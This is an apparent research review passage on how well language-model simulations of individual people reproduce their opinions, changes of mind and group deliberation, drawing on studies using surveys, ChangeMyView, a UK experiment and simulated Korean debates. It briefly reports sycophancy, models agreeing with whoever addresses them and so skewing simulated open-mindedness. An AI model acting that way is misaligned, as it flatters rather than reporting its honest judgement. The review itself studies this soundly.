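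Both groups ran a check that supports this explanation. They trained decision trees on the same personal records, together with other people's actual answers to the question. The trees needed about 200 people's answers to match the interview simulations at Stanford, and about 180 to match the correlation of the full-record simulations at Columbia, so the language models were using the information they had about equally well in both places. But at Columbia, even trees trained on 650 people's answers stayed below a correlation of 0.29, so the record probably didn't contain much that would predict those outcomes. Inconsistency in the participants' own answers would also lower the correlation, but nobody retested them on the new questions.

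The results of the Stanford games support the same conclusion. The people, interviews and model were the same, but the record helped the simulations match people's opinions and not their choices with money.

The language model's familiarity with the General Social Survey may also have helped. Researchers have published on the survey for half a century, and the model's training data surely included much about which answers go together. The Columbia group saw a hint of this familiarity advantage in two experiments on the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. The simulations showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment and none in a new one. Asking the Stanford participants the Columbia questions would allow a cleaner comparison, but nobody has done this.

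The Columbia questions are probably the better guide for moral reflection. People who reflect for long enough will reach questions that no survey has asked, and the evidence in their records will become increasingly indirect. Moral questions also often have one answer that looks more respectable than the others, and the Columbia simulations did worse on questions of this kind, apparently because they tended to give the respectable answer.

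### Knowing too much and reasoning too well

The Columbia simulations were hyper-rational in a more literal sense than the Stanford ones. They answered factual questions almost perfectly where the people they simulated made mistakes, and they had stronger quantitative intuition. Zhang and Ma (2026) examined this further in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, using the same public data set to test six other models for sixteen effects from the psychology of judgment that the real participants had been tested for. The worst model reproduced five effects and the best reproduced eleven.

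Some simulations fail to match people because they choose the right answer too often. An anchoring experiment shows people an irrelevant number, which usually pulls their guesses towards it, then asks them to estimate how many African countries there are. One model gave the correct figure, 54, for 99.95% of its simulated people. In a betting task where the best policy is to back the likelier outcome every time, all the simulations did so, but only 30% of the real participants did.

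One failure that bears directly on ethics involves omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. In a scenario about a vaccine that carries some risk, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but the refusal rate among simulations ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across the five models with reported figures. Philosophers still argue about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, though many psychologists would call the human answer a mistake. A person who feels the difference strongly would therefore be represented in the discussion by a simulation whose answers barely reflect it. Whether or not a simulated reflector should keep such habits, these simulations lost them without anyone deciding that they should.

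Zhang and Ma found the same split between measures as in the Stanford games. Accuracy across the tasks was 68% to 72%, and a person's overall pattern of answers correlated fairly well with the simulation's. But on single questions, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The simulations predicted answers to personality questions better when the record contained closely related traits, and those traits alone worked nearly as well as the full record. Even then, individual questions carried different weight in the simulated personalities than in the human ones, so the same openness score may not mean quite the same thing for a simulation as for a person.

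In September 2026, Pew Research Center published its own test of synthetic respondents, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026). The synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. The test concerned whole populations, so it can't show how well a simulation matches one person, but both errors resemble distortions in the Stanford table. An old survey may be better than simulations for estimating what a population thinks. The public 2022 General Social Survey came closer to the spread of answers in the Stanford sample than any of the simulations did, although it was much worse at predicting individuals.

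### From present answers to deliberation

A good match on present answers helps in simulating reflection because the simulation then starts from roughly the person's actual views. If a simulation of a devout pacifist begins by favouring a larger army, researchers can reject it without waiting for its conclusions. The Stanford results suggest that a detailed record of a person can usually prevent errors this crude on familiar topics.

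A person's starting point also includes how firmly they hold each view. When the researchers ran the same Opus 5.5 simulations twice, the simulations gave the same survey answers about 95% of the time, while the people repeated their own answers about 80% of the time. A person who wavers between two answers may be the one an argument could move. The simulation consistently gives one of those answers, and if it is the right one, it is scored as accurate even though the wavering is missing.

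Simulated opinions are also too consistent with one another, which could have a similar effect. People often start to rethink a moral view because it conflicts with something else they believe. For example, a woman who eats meat but can't bear cruelty to dogs has a reason to reconsider her views. A simulation of her that lacks such conflicts may have less reason to reflect than she does, even if it gives most of her answers correctly.

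A simulation can also predict a person's answer correctly without capturing her reasons for it. In one of the Stanford interviews, the participant said that she was very liberal in almost all situations, and Opus 5.5 used this to infer her view of the death penalty. That is a sensible way to predict a survey answer, but people oppose the death penalty for different reasons. Some fear executing the innocent, some think the state has no right to kill, and some had a relative on death row. Proof that a new forensic method never convicts the wrong person might persuade the first group but would not persuade the second. A simulation based only on the fact that she is liberal would give the same answer as all of these people today. Testing whether it captures her reasons would require giving her and the simulation the same new argument and checking whether their answers change in the same way.

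## Can a simulation predict how a new argument changes a person's mind?

Several research groups have run tests of roughly this kind, and simulations do much worse on them than at predicting people's present answers. The scores can mislead, because a simulation can correctly predict most people's opinions after an argument without identifying who was persuaded.

### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose 100 people read an argument for giving up meat, and 10 of them change their view. A simulation that predicts no change for anyone is 90% accurate but identifies none of those 10. A second simulation predicts that 10 people will change their view, and 5 of them do. It is also 90% accurate, because it misses 5 people and wrongly picks 5 others, but it identifies 5 of the people who were persuaded, while picking 10 people at random would identify only 1 on average.

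Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, distinguishes the two simulations. It is κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of cases in which prediction and person agree, and *c* is the share in which they would agree by luck, given how often the simulation predicts a change and how often people report one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. A simulation that never predicts change agrees with these people 90% of the time, the same as expected by luck, so its kappa is 0. For the simulation that names ten people, the agreement expected by luck is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

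When people rate their agreement on a scale, researchers can correlate the predicted change with the actual change. Correlating the final ratings instead would overstate how well the simulation predicts change, since somebody who starts at 90 out of 100 will usually finish near 90 whatever they read. The average error matters too, because a simulation that predicted exactly half of everyone's change would still get a perfect correlation of 1.

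A simulation can even be wrong about people's answers and right about how the answers change. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out the conditions for this, using a model by Patryk Perkowski. If *b*₀ is the simulations' average error without the argument and *b*₁ their average error with it, then

simulated change = real change + (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

An error that stays the same drops out. An error that the argument itself causes does not, however accurate the simulation was beforehand.

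Both cases occurred in the Columbia study of digital twins. Peng and colleagues showed 999 people and their simulations job advertisements in which either a hiring team or an algorithm would screen the applicants. The simulations overestimated people's confidence of being hired by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but algorithmic screening lowered that confidence by similar small amounts in both groups (0.11 for people and 0.05 for simulations). People also rated a firm using an algorithm 0.59 points less sociable, while their simulations, which had all five hundred of each person's earlier answers, rated it only 0.09 points less sociable.

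### Persuasion on ChangeMyView

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies to 2,262 posts. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta without further discussion, and the other came from the same discussion and had not. The researchers told eight language models to act as the poster, showed them the post and one reply at a time, and asked whether the reply had changed their view.

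Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy and a kappa of 0. The best model, GPT-5.5, was correct about 59% of the time (kappa 0.178), and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, about 54% (kappa 0.079).

Models with similar overall scores made opposite mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded the posters, but also 75% of those that had not. GLM-4.7 accepted 38% of the persuasive replies and 27% of the others. A simulation running on Gemini would accept most arguments and one running on GLM-4.7 would reject most, however persuadable the original person was.

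Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models. But replies with more words that were not in the original post were more likely to persuade people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no effect) and less likely to persuade the models (0.91). This difference is worrying for moral reflection, because the important arguments may well be the ones that raise something the person had never considered. Confident wording also helped persuade people but made no clear difference to the models.

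Simulated posters were persuaded less by emotion and more by credibility (appeals to expertise, authority or personal experience) than real posters were. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of real posters but only 24% of simulated ones, on average. That gap is uncertain because only about 1% of the replies, roughly sixty, relied on emotion alone. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility were much more common, and they persuaded 57% of real posters and 66% of simulated ones. The models' accuracy did not differ consistently between claims about facts, values and policy, so moral opinions were neither harder nor easier to predict than others.

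Telling the models to play the poster had a large effect of its own. When Chen and colleagues instead asked them to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster would be persuaded, all eight predicted fewer changes of mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite almost exactly reversed its errors, from wrongly accepting 37.6% of all replies and wrongly rejecting 8.0% as the poster to wrongly accepting 8.6% and wrongly rejecting 38.2% as an observer. It gave the same verdict in both roles only 41% of the time. The researchers suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. If so, a simulated person's open-mindedness could depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the person.

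The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so even the lowest agreement between two models was slightly higher than the highest agreement between a model and the posters. If researchers simulated the same person with several models and found that the same argument changed the simulated person's mind each time, this would be weaker evidence about the real person than it seemed, because the models may just tend to favor the same arguments.

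These simulations were based only on a forum post, without an interview, a biography or earlier discussions. A post contains the poster's reasons, which a demographic profile lacks, but it shows little about how the poster handles disagreement. Deltas are also imperfect evidence. A poster may have changed their mind later in the same exchange, which counts here as a failure, or may never have read the reply properly. Even a perfect copy of the poster would therefore score below 1, but this noise probably doesn't explain a kappa under 0.2.

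### A simulation for each participant

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three comments from ChangeMyView, and rated it again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This gave 1,173 cases in which a person's mind could have changed.

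The researchers then built a simulation of every participant with each of six models. The prompt contained the participant's first rating, their familiarity with the topic, their demographics and the results of a short personality test, followed by the same three comments. The simulation had to give the second rating and rank the comments.

| Underlying model | Average difference (person minus simulation) | Average size of error | Match in ranking the comments |
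|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 | −0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | −0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference and the second-largest errors about individuals. Errors that large might be tolerable in a survey of a population, but they make a simulation useless for predicting what one particular person would conclude.

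An error of 0.64 points does not by itself show that the simulations predict changes of mind well, because many people did not change their answers at all. Predicting no change for anyone would produce an average error equal to the average distance people moved. The study's main comparison leaves out this baseline, so it does not show how much the simulations improve on repeating each person's first answer.

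People also kept their original views more often than the simulations did, but those who changed their minds moved further. The simulations made small adjustments more often, and most of them gave too few extreme answers. A simulation that shifts slightly after each argument would poorly represent a person who ignores nine arguments and is completely won over by the tenth.

The last column of the table, which bears most directly on people's reasons, gives a rank correlation. It is 1 when the person and the simulation put the comments in the same order and averages 0 when the orders are unrelated. All six models scored about 0, so the simulations showed no sign of predicting which arguments had convinced which people. People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, whereas each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was simulating. Participants ranked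 the comments only once, however, so some of their rankings may have been close to arbitrary.

The wording of the statement affected some simulations more than it affected people. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of universal basic income and half saw one against it. After the comments, people's support fell by similar amounts in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. In the Gemini simulations, support fell by 0.54 points with the statement in favour and by 0.05 points with the statement against.

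The person's first rating was the most useful information in the prompt. When Pohl and colleagues withheld it and had the six models guess it from the rest of the profile, all six got the spread of starting opinions wrong, and their final ratings then differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. This is consistent with the human data, in which these facts hardly predicted how the participants' opinions changed.

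Models do somewhat better when they can read what a person said during the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot that in most conditions had a hidden aim. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Four models then predicted the second rating from the first rating and the whole conversation. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding demographics and personality scores improved one model's predictions slightly and made little difference to the other three.

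A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how far people's ratings moved. The best model's typical error (the root mean square) was 20 points, only slightly better than the error of about 22 points from predicting the average change for everyone. Part of the correlation may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. The models could also read the person's own replies, and a reply such as "I hadn't thought of that" makes the change easier to guess. A simulation used for moral reflection would have to produce those replies itself.

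### Tracking beliefs explicitly

Most of these simulations have no definite procedure for changing beliefs, so how far an argument moves the simulated person depends on the underlying model. Two groups have tried to add such a procedure.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, began by recording how people change their minds during a conversation. GPT-5 argued with each participant, who rated their belief again after every message. The researchers grouped some participants by their ratings and found two clusters of similar size. People in one cluster barely changed their ratings, while those in the other changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

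The researchers modeled the simulated people with Bayesian networks, which are sets of beliefs linked by probabilities so that a change in one affects the others. The claim that social media are making people stupid, for example, might depend partly on a belief that short videos reduce attention span. Each claim had a network with three or four supporting beliefs on average. When a message arrived, a language model split it into separate points and judged which beliefs each point supported or undermined, and how much the point relied on logic, emotion or authority. A fixed rule then adjusted the probabilities, giving more weight to the kind of appeal that the simulated person responded to. The language model then wrote a reply that fit the updated beliefs.

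The network kept simulations from being moved more by repetition than by arguments. One test used a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary simulations moved 0.076 further in response to this persuader than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, an ordinary simulation moved by 0.003 when GPT-5 argued with it and by 0.89 when the persuader repeated itself. Simulations with a network moved 0.069 less in response to repetition than to arguments. They were also less biased toward being persuaded by one side of an issue.

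The size of the improvement depends on the test. GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations seemed, giving the network simulations 81.3 out of 100, ordinary simulations 64.7 and real people 80.0. But the ChangeMyView results cast doubt on how well language models represent the way people change their minds. When Moore and colleagues compared the simulations with real people who had started from similar beliefs, the average error was 0.1429 with the network and 0.1454 without it, an improvement of less than 2%. They call this a pilot signal, and it comes from a single topic.

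The network was also built for the claim rather than for an individual. Someone could build one for a particular person by asking which beliefs support her view and how much each matters. Such networks could distinguish between people who oppose the death penalty for different reasons, since an argument against a belief would move only those whose networks contained it. This seems the most promising use of the method. But the list of beliefs is fixed in advance, and a good moral argument sometimes works by adding a new one.

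Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, start from equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people respond to evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A model named after the economist David Grether adds two exponents:

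new odds = (earlier odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. Someone with a β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and someone with an α below 1 gives too little weight to their prior beliefs. Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 3 that a defendant is guilty, then hears testimony that is six times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Bayes' rule gives odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of guilt. A juror with a β of 0.5 and an α of 1 would reach only 45%.

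The researchers put such equations into prompts, and also trained three small models to follow them, using trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Large models could roughly follow the equations from a prompt alone. Small ones mostly could not, but training reduced their average error by 26.5%, even with exponents and other settings outside the range used in training. The error was measured against the equation's answers, so the result shows that a model can learn to behave like the equation, but not whether people do.

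A comparison with real verdicts is more relevant. The researchers estimated the exponents that best fitted the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases in total. Prompts containing these exponents matched the verdicts better than prompts describing a persona, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1% with the stronger models. Some of this gain may simply reflect information about how severe each court was, since the exponents were estimated from its verdicts. Juries decided the Old Bailey verdicts, so the exponents also do not describe one person's mind.

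For a particular original, α and β would compactly record whether she is stubborn or easily swayed, a trait the ChangeMyView simulations took from the underlying model. But the equation also requires the strength of the evidence as an input. People can at least argue sensibly about how much a witness's testimony should count. When the evidence is a thought experiment about whether it is wrong to create unhappy people, their disagreement is usually about its strength, and Cheng and colleagues offer no way to measure that for an individual.

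### Would a richer personal record help?

Simulations based on demographics and personality tests did poorly. A two-hour interview contains much more information, so it might work better, though the most direct evidence is discouraging. In *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or local building rules and asked them to explain their reasoning aloud. A separate questionnaire asked how their opinions would change under new conditions, for instance if camera footage was kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. The researchers kept data from 54 participants.

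From the interview, GPT-4o correctly identified people's current views on particular considerations 75% of the time, while people who answered again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 85% of the time. For opinions under the new conditions, GPT-4o scored 63% and people scored 86%, with answers close to the original counted as correct. The gap therefore grew from about 10 points to about 23. The human figures are rough because the repeat group had only 13 people.

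Giving the models more of the interview seemed to improve their accuracy on present opinions by up to 5 points, though this could have been chance. It changed their accuracy on new opinions by less than one point. When GPT-4o was given the same person's interview on a different topic, its score fell from 63% to 45%. It had apparently matched the question to relevant remarks, without learning a way of reasoning that applied to both cameras and healthcare. This is a serious weakness for moral reflection, which is supposed to reach topics the interview didn't cover.

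The participants said how they would react to a hypothetical change, and they may react differently to a real argument. GPT-4o is also an old model. But Pohl and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not reliably better at predicting the effect of arguments, and GPT-5.5, the best model in the ChangeMyView comparison, had a kappa of only 0.178. A better model will probably help, but there is no sign yet that it would be enough.

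A longer record of the usual kind should mainly help a simulation get the person's starting view right. The simulations in the UK experiment failed without this, and a good interviewer could also draw out the reasons behind the view. Predicting how an argument changes the view probably requires a different record, showing what the person thought before meeting an argument, what the argument was, what they thought afterwards, and what they said had moved them. Few people keep such notes, but a researcher could collect them by giving someone a few dozen arguments over several months, and could fine-tune a model on similar records from thousands of other people. Fine-tuning on other people's answers improved predictions of present opinions in the Stanford study, so it might also improve predictions of change, but none of these experiments tried it.

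It is also unclear how accurate the predictions could become. Researchers can't measure retest agreement for a new argument, because the argument is no longer new the second time. Whether an argument persuades someone also depends partly on things that no record will include, such as how tired they were or whom they had just been talking to. A brain emulation started from an earlier scan would miss some of these too.

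## Do simulated people deliberate together as real people do?

Advocates of a long reflection mostly picture it as a conversation in which people raise objections, hear replies and sometimes concede. A simulation in such a conversation has to respond to whatever the others say, and the others may be simulations running on the same model.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that when speakers in simulated debates changed sides, it was mostly not because of what they had heard. Transcripts of such debates still look convincing, because the speakers answer one another and many of them change sides.

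### Debates with nobody listening

The researchers began with 640 invented South Korean citizens, each with a demographic profile and a short life story. Six language models played these citizens and answered eight policy questions from two national surveys, choosing between two positions on each. Because the profiles did not describe real people, these were not yet simulations in the sense used here.

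The invented citizens represented the country badly. The share of them choosing a position differed from the share in the real survey by 23 to 31 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The citizens simulated with the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, were also too alike. On three questions with the original answer options, two invented citizens of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same pair of options about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

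The researchers put the citizens in groups of six to debate, usually with three on each side. In each of three rounds, every member read the discussion so far and spoke once. Members then privately chose a position again, and between 41% and 50% changed sides, depending on the model.

The most informative part of the study is a control called a sealed monologue, in which the same citizens spoke three times on the same question but saw only their own earlier turns. Between 39% and 44% still changed sides, and the groups reached nearly the same result as after a debate. On housing policy, an average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol members backed the same position after a debate, compared with 5.55 after monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference across questions was probably less than half a member per group.

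GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers when asked the question again without any member speaking, but the groups stayed close to an even split. So writing out their views seems to have moved the members towards a position the model already favoured. On six of seven questions, groups that started evenly split or unanimous on either side ended close together, sometimes with a majority for a position that no member had held at the start. This agreement probably came from the single model behind all six members, so it isn't the good sign that agreement from different starting points would normally be.

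The other members did have a little influence. The final count differed between a group's debate and its monologues by about a third of a member more than it differed between two runs of the same monologues. Most of this extra difference came from the one question on which the invented citizens were really divided, whether environmental policy should rely on penalties or on voluntary effort. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) similarly separates the influence of others from the changes a model makes when it reconsiders its answers alone, but for multiple-choice questions.

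Real people also change their minds while thinking alone, and the researchers didn't have a group of Koreans do the same task in isolation. The control therefore can't be used to measure how much more real people depend on one another than simulated people do. But it does show that a simulated person's change of sides during a debate is poor evidence that the debate caused it.

### Reminding a speaker of their position

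In another version, the first prompt included a line naming the side that the citizen supported. The share who changed sides fell from 48% to 0% with GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% with the other five models. Citizens kept a position the researchers had assigned nearly as often as one they had chosen, so the line probably did not bring out a deeper conviction. The models may have treated the line as an instruction.

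The effect lasted because the simulated citizens kept rereading what they had said. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, hiding a citizen's own turns before the private vote raised the share who left their assigned side from 0% to 47%, while hiding an ally's turns did not change it.

This is a problem for simulating reflection, because the speaker drifts to the model's preferred answer without a reminder and hardly moves at all with one. A detailed personal record might work as a long series of reminders, since it states the person's views in their own words, though nobody has tested this. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem. Two language models judged the debates, and they scored those in which nobody changed sides at least as high for reasoning, respect and replies to others as those in which many did.

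### A real panel on two nuclear reactors

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before giving it any information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of discussion.

For each of the six models, Jang and colleagues built 498 simulations of people who had answered the first survey, using only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulations read a short summary of each side's arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who wanted to finish the reactors, leaving out anyone undecided.

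| | First survey | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
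| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The balance of opinion on the real panel hardly changed, while on some of the simulated panels it changed a lot. All six ended with a majority against finishing the reactors. Once again, the debates and the monologues gave similar results, at most nine points apart. Reminding the simulations of the person's real first answer brought the totals closer to the real panel's, but mostly because the simulations returned to whichever side the prompt named.

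Historical information from training doesn't explain the models' errors. All six could correctly identify the panel's recommendation to finish the reactors, but giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the real result.

The percentages stayed steady even though many members of the real panel made up their minds. The undecided share fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% by the end. Indecision also fell in the simulations. When the researchers let the simulated people reserve judgment, between 11% and 67% did so at first and between 0% and 27% did so after the debate.

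The comparison puts the simulations at a disadvantage in some ways. They had only five facts about each person and a few short turns to deliberate, while the real participants had three days with experts and moderators. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A better record of each person would probably improve the simulations' starting opinions, but it is less clear that it would make them take one another's arguments into account.

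Another test suggests that simulated people might not deliberate together as real people do. Each simulation read an argument against its current position. Among the GPT-6-sol simulations, 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. In all six models, an argument persuaded fewer simulations when it was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label. People also care who is speaking, and nobody ran this test on the panel, but a group whose members discount each other's arguments this heavily has little to gain from deliberating together.

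A second test of deliberation, *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), asked people and simulated respondents for their opinions before and after they read the same balanced information. All five leading models it tested also failed to reproduce the changes in people's opinions, mainly on content that touched on their identity.

### Starting opinions and hidden anchors

The usual mathematical description of a group discussion is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. As *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets it out, each person's opinion is a number, and in each round

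new opinion = (1 − *s*) × (weighted average of current opinions) + *s* × (the person's first opinion).

The number *s* is the person's stubbornness, from 0 for someone who only averages opinions to 1 for someone who never changes theirs.

Suppose Anna and Ben are discussing whether humanity is responsible for the suffering of wild animals. Anna starts with a confidence of 0.2 that it is, and Ben with 0.8. Each gives equal weight to their own current opinion and the other's, but Anna's stubbornness is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.2. Their starting average is 0.5, so after one round Anna is at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 and Ben is at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. If they continue, Anna settles at about 0.29 and Ben at about 0.46. They never quite agree, and neither can go below 0.2 or above 0.8, because an average lies between the numbers being averaged.

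Groups of language models sometimes break this limit. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, explain this by adding a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps pulling a speaker whatever the others say and whatever the speaker said at first. With two speakers, their formula is

new opinion = current opinion + α × (other's opinion − current opinion) + β × (anchor − current opinion).

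If Anna and Ben have the same anchor, 0.95, and α and β are both 0.3, they are at about 0.61 and 0.67 after one round, and both have reached 0.84 by the fourth. Both are then more confident than either was at the start, although neither had heard the other express that much confidence.

Pokharel and Dantu tested three models on medical diagnosis. Three copies of a model each gave probabilities for a list of diseases, then revised them over five rounds after seeing one neighbour's answer. In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value, compared with 23% of runs with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. The anchors influenced answers about equally strongly in all three models, but Llama's were much further from its starting opinions.

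Adding a term to a formula always improves its fit to old data, so the researchers also used the formula to predict runs it had not been fitted to. Including the anchor clearly improved the predictions for Llama, made no real difference on average for Qwen and made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss. The researchers admit that, on this evidence, the hidden anchor is almost entirely limited to one model. It is also only inferred from the answers, and nobody has found it inside the model.

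Leaving the starting range can be reasonable. Two doctors who reach the same diagnosis from separate evidence should both become more confident. But copies of one model that have read the same symptoms have no separate evidence. Llama, which moved the most, was also the least accurate. It gave the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

Other results are mixed. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that most of its models roughly followed the Friedkin–Johnsen formula, although they had been prompted to consider their initial beliefs. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a constant bias to the formula because its models favored one side regardless of their initial opinions. Jang and colleagues did not fit an anchor to their debates, but a common anchor would explain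 why groups with opposite starting positions ended up at the same position.

### Human groups and model groups

For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans in groups of four, in which each person chatted with each of the others in turn. They then simulated each participant from that person's demographics, initial opinion and reasons for it, and first public post. Private opinions converged more among the simulations than among the people. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation within a group fell by 0.34 among simulations running on a small Llama model and by 0.10 among people. One participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but that person's simulation announced a change of opinion and moved from the lowest point on the scale to the highest. Fine-tuning on real discussions can make simulated groups behave more like human ones.

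After fine-tuning on other groups' conversations, the fall was only 0.06, and the model also predicted individual changes of opinion better, even on new topics. The experiments with single arguments did not include this kind of fine-tuning. The errors were still larger when simulations talked to each other than when they continued a conversation between real people, which is a bad sign for long discussions between simulations.

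Chuang and colleagues also found that the simulations moved too readily towards their partners' positions, which seems to contradict the Korean result. But somebody who starts at one end of a scale will usually have a partner nearer the middle, so any drift towards the middle looks like agreement with the partner. Having each simulation reflect alone, with no input from a partner, would have helped to distinguish drift from agreement.

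Groups of language models can also make the same shift in moral judgment as human groups, but for different reasons. Human groups tend to accept harming one person to save several more readily than individuals do. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found the same shift in all six models they tested when two or three copies discussed dilemmas in which someone must directly harm another person. Earlier research had traced the human shift to greater attention to consequences. Some of the models instead became more willing to break moral rules, and groups running on Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall outcomes. None of the models was imitating a particular person. The groups also went through six rounds of writing while the copies working alone did not, so discussion may not account for the whole shift.

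*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to score people and models from 0 (compliant) to 100 (persuasive). The models scored between 86 and 95. People generally scored lower and differed more from one another.

The models then played Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them and vote them out. The more compliant models won 54% to 57% of their games, and the more persuasive ones won 40% to 51%. Compliance also helped with deception, since compliant models won 45% of their games as werewolves and persuasive ones won 10%.

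For the human comparison, one person joined seven models. The person's side won seven of ten games when the person played against the werewolves, and eight of ten when the person was a werewolf. He and colleagues consider this consistent in direction with the model-only games, where the corresponding figures were 90% and 45%. The closest match was in how long players survived when the person was not a werewolf. The study included only ten games of each kind and no all-human groups, so it provides little evidence about whether human and model groups deliberate alike.

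### What a simulated assembly can supply

A simulated assembly is more useful for collecting arguments. In the Korean debates, the average GPT-6-sol speaker gave 2.3 distinct reasons in the first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters of speakers had given reasons for both sides by the end. Someone preparing a real discussion could use these reasons to find objections they had missed.

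Simulating an assembly may not be necessary to produce these arguments. The judges rated the reasoning in the sealed monologues at least as highly as the reasoning in the debates, so asking a model to write at length from several points of view might work as well. The invented citizens also gave similar survey answers, which suggests that some perspectives would be missing. Jang and colleagues could not identify which ones because they had no record of the arguments that real Koreans make on these questions.

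Simulations can also comment on a proposal without having to persuade one another. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2,290 people in the UK who had written opinions on political questions. A model drafted a statement for each group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers fine-tuned other language models to write these criticisms on the participants' behalf. Even when simulations replaced everyone in a group, the revised statement scored about as well on predicted approval as the one revised using the participants' own criticisms.

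Another language model made that prediction, and the simulations were already based on each participant's written opinion. The participants had never seen each other's comments, so there was no discussion to reproduce. Jarrett and colleagues propose using such simulations to test procedures before real people use them, but do not recommend them as substitutes for people in making the decision.

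## Can the results be stretched to years of reflection?

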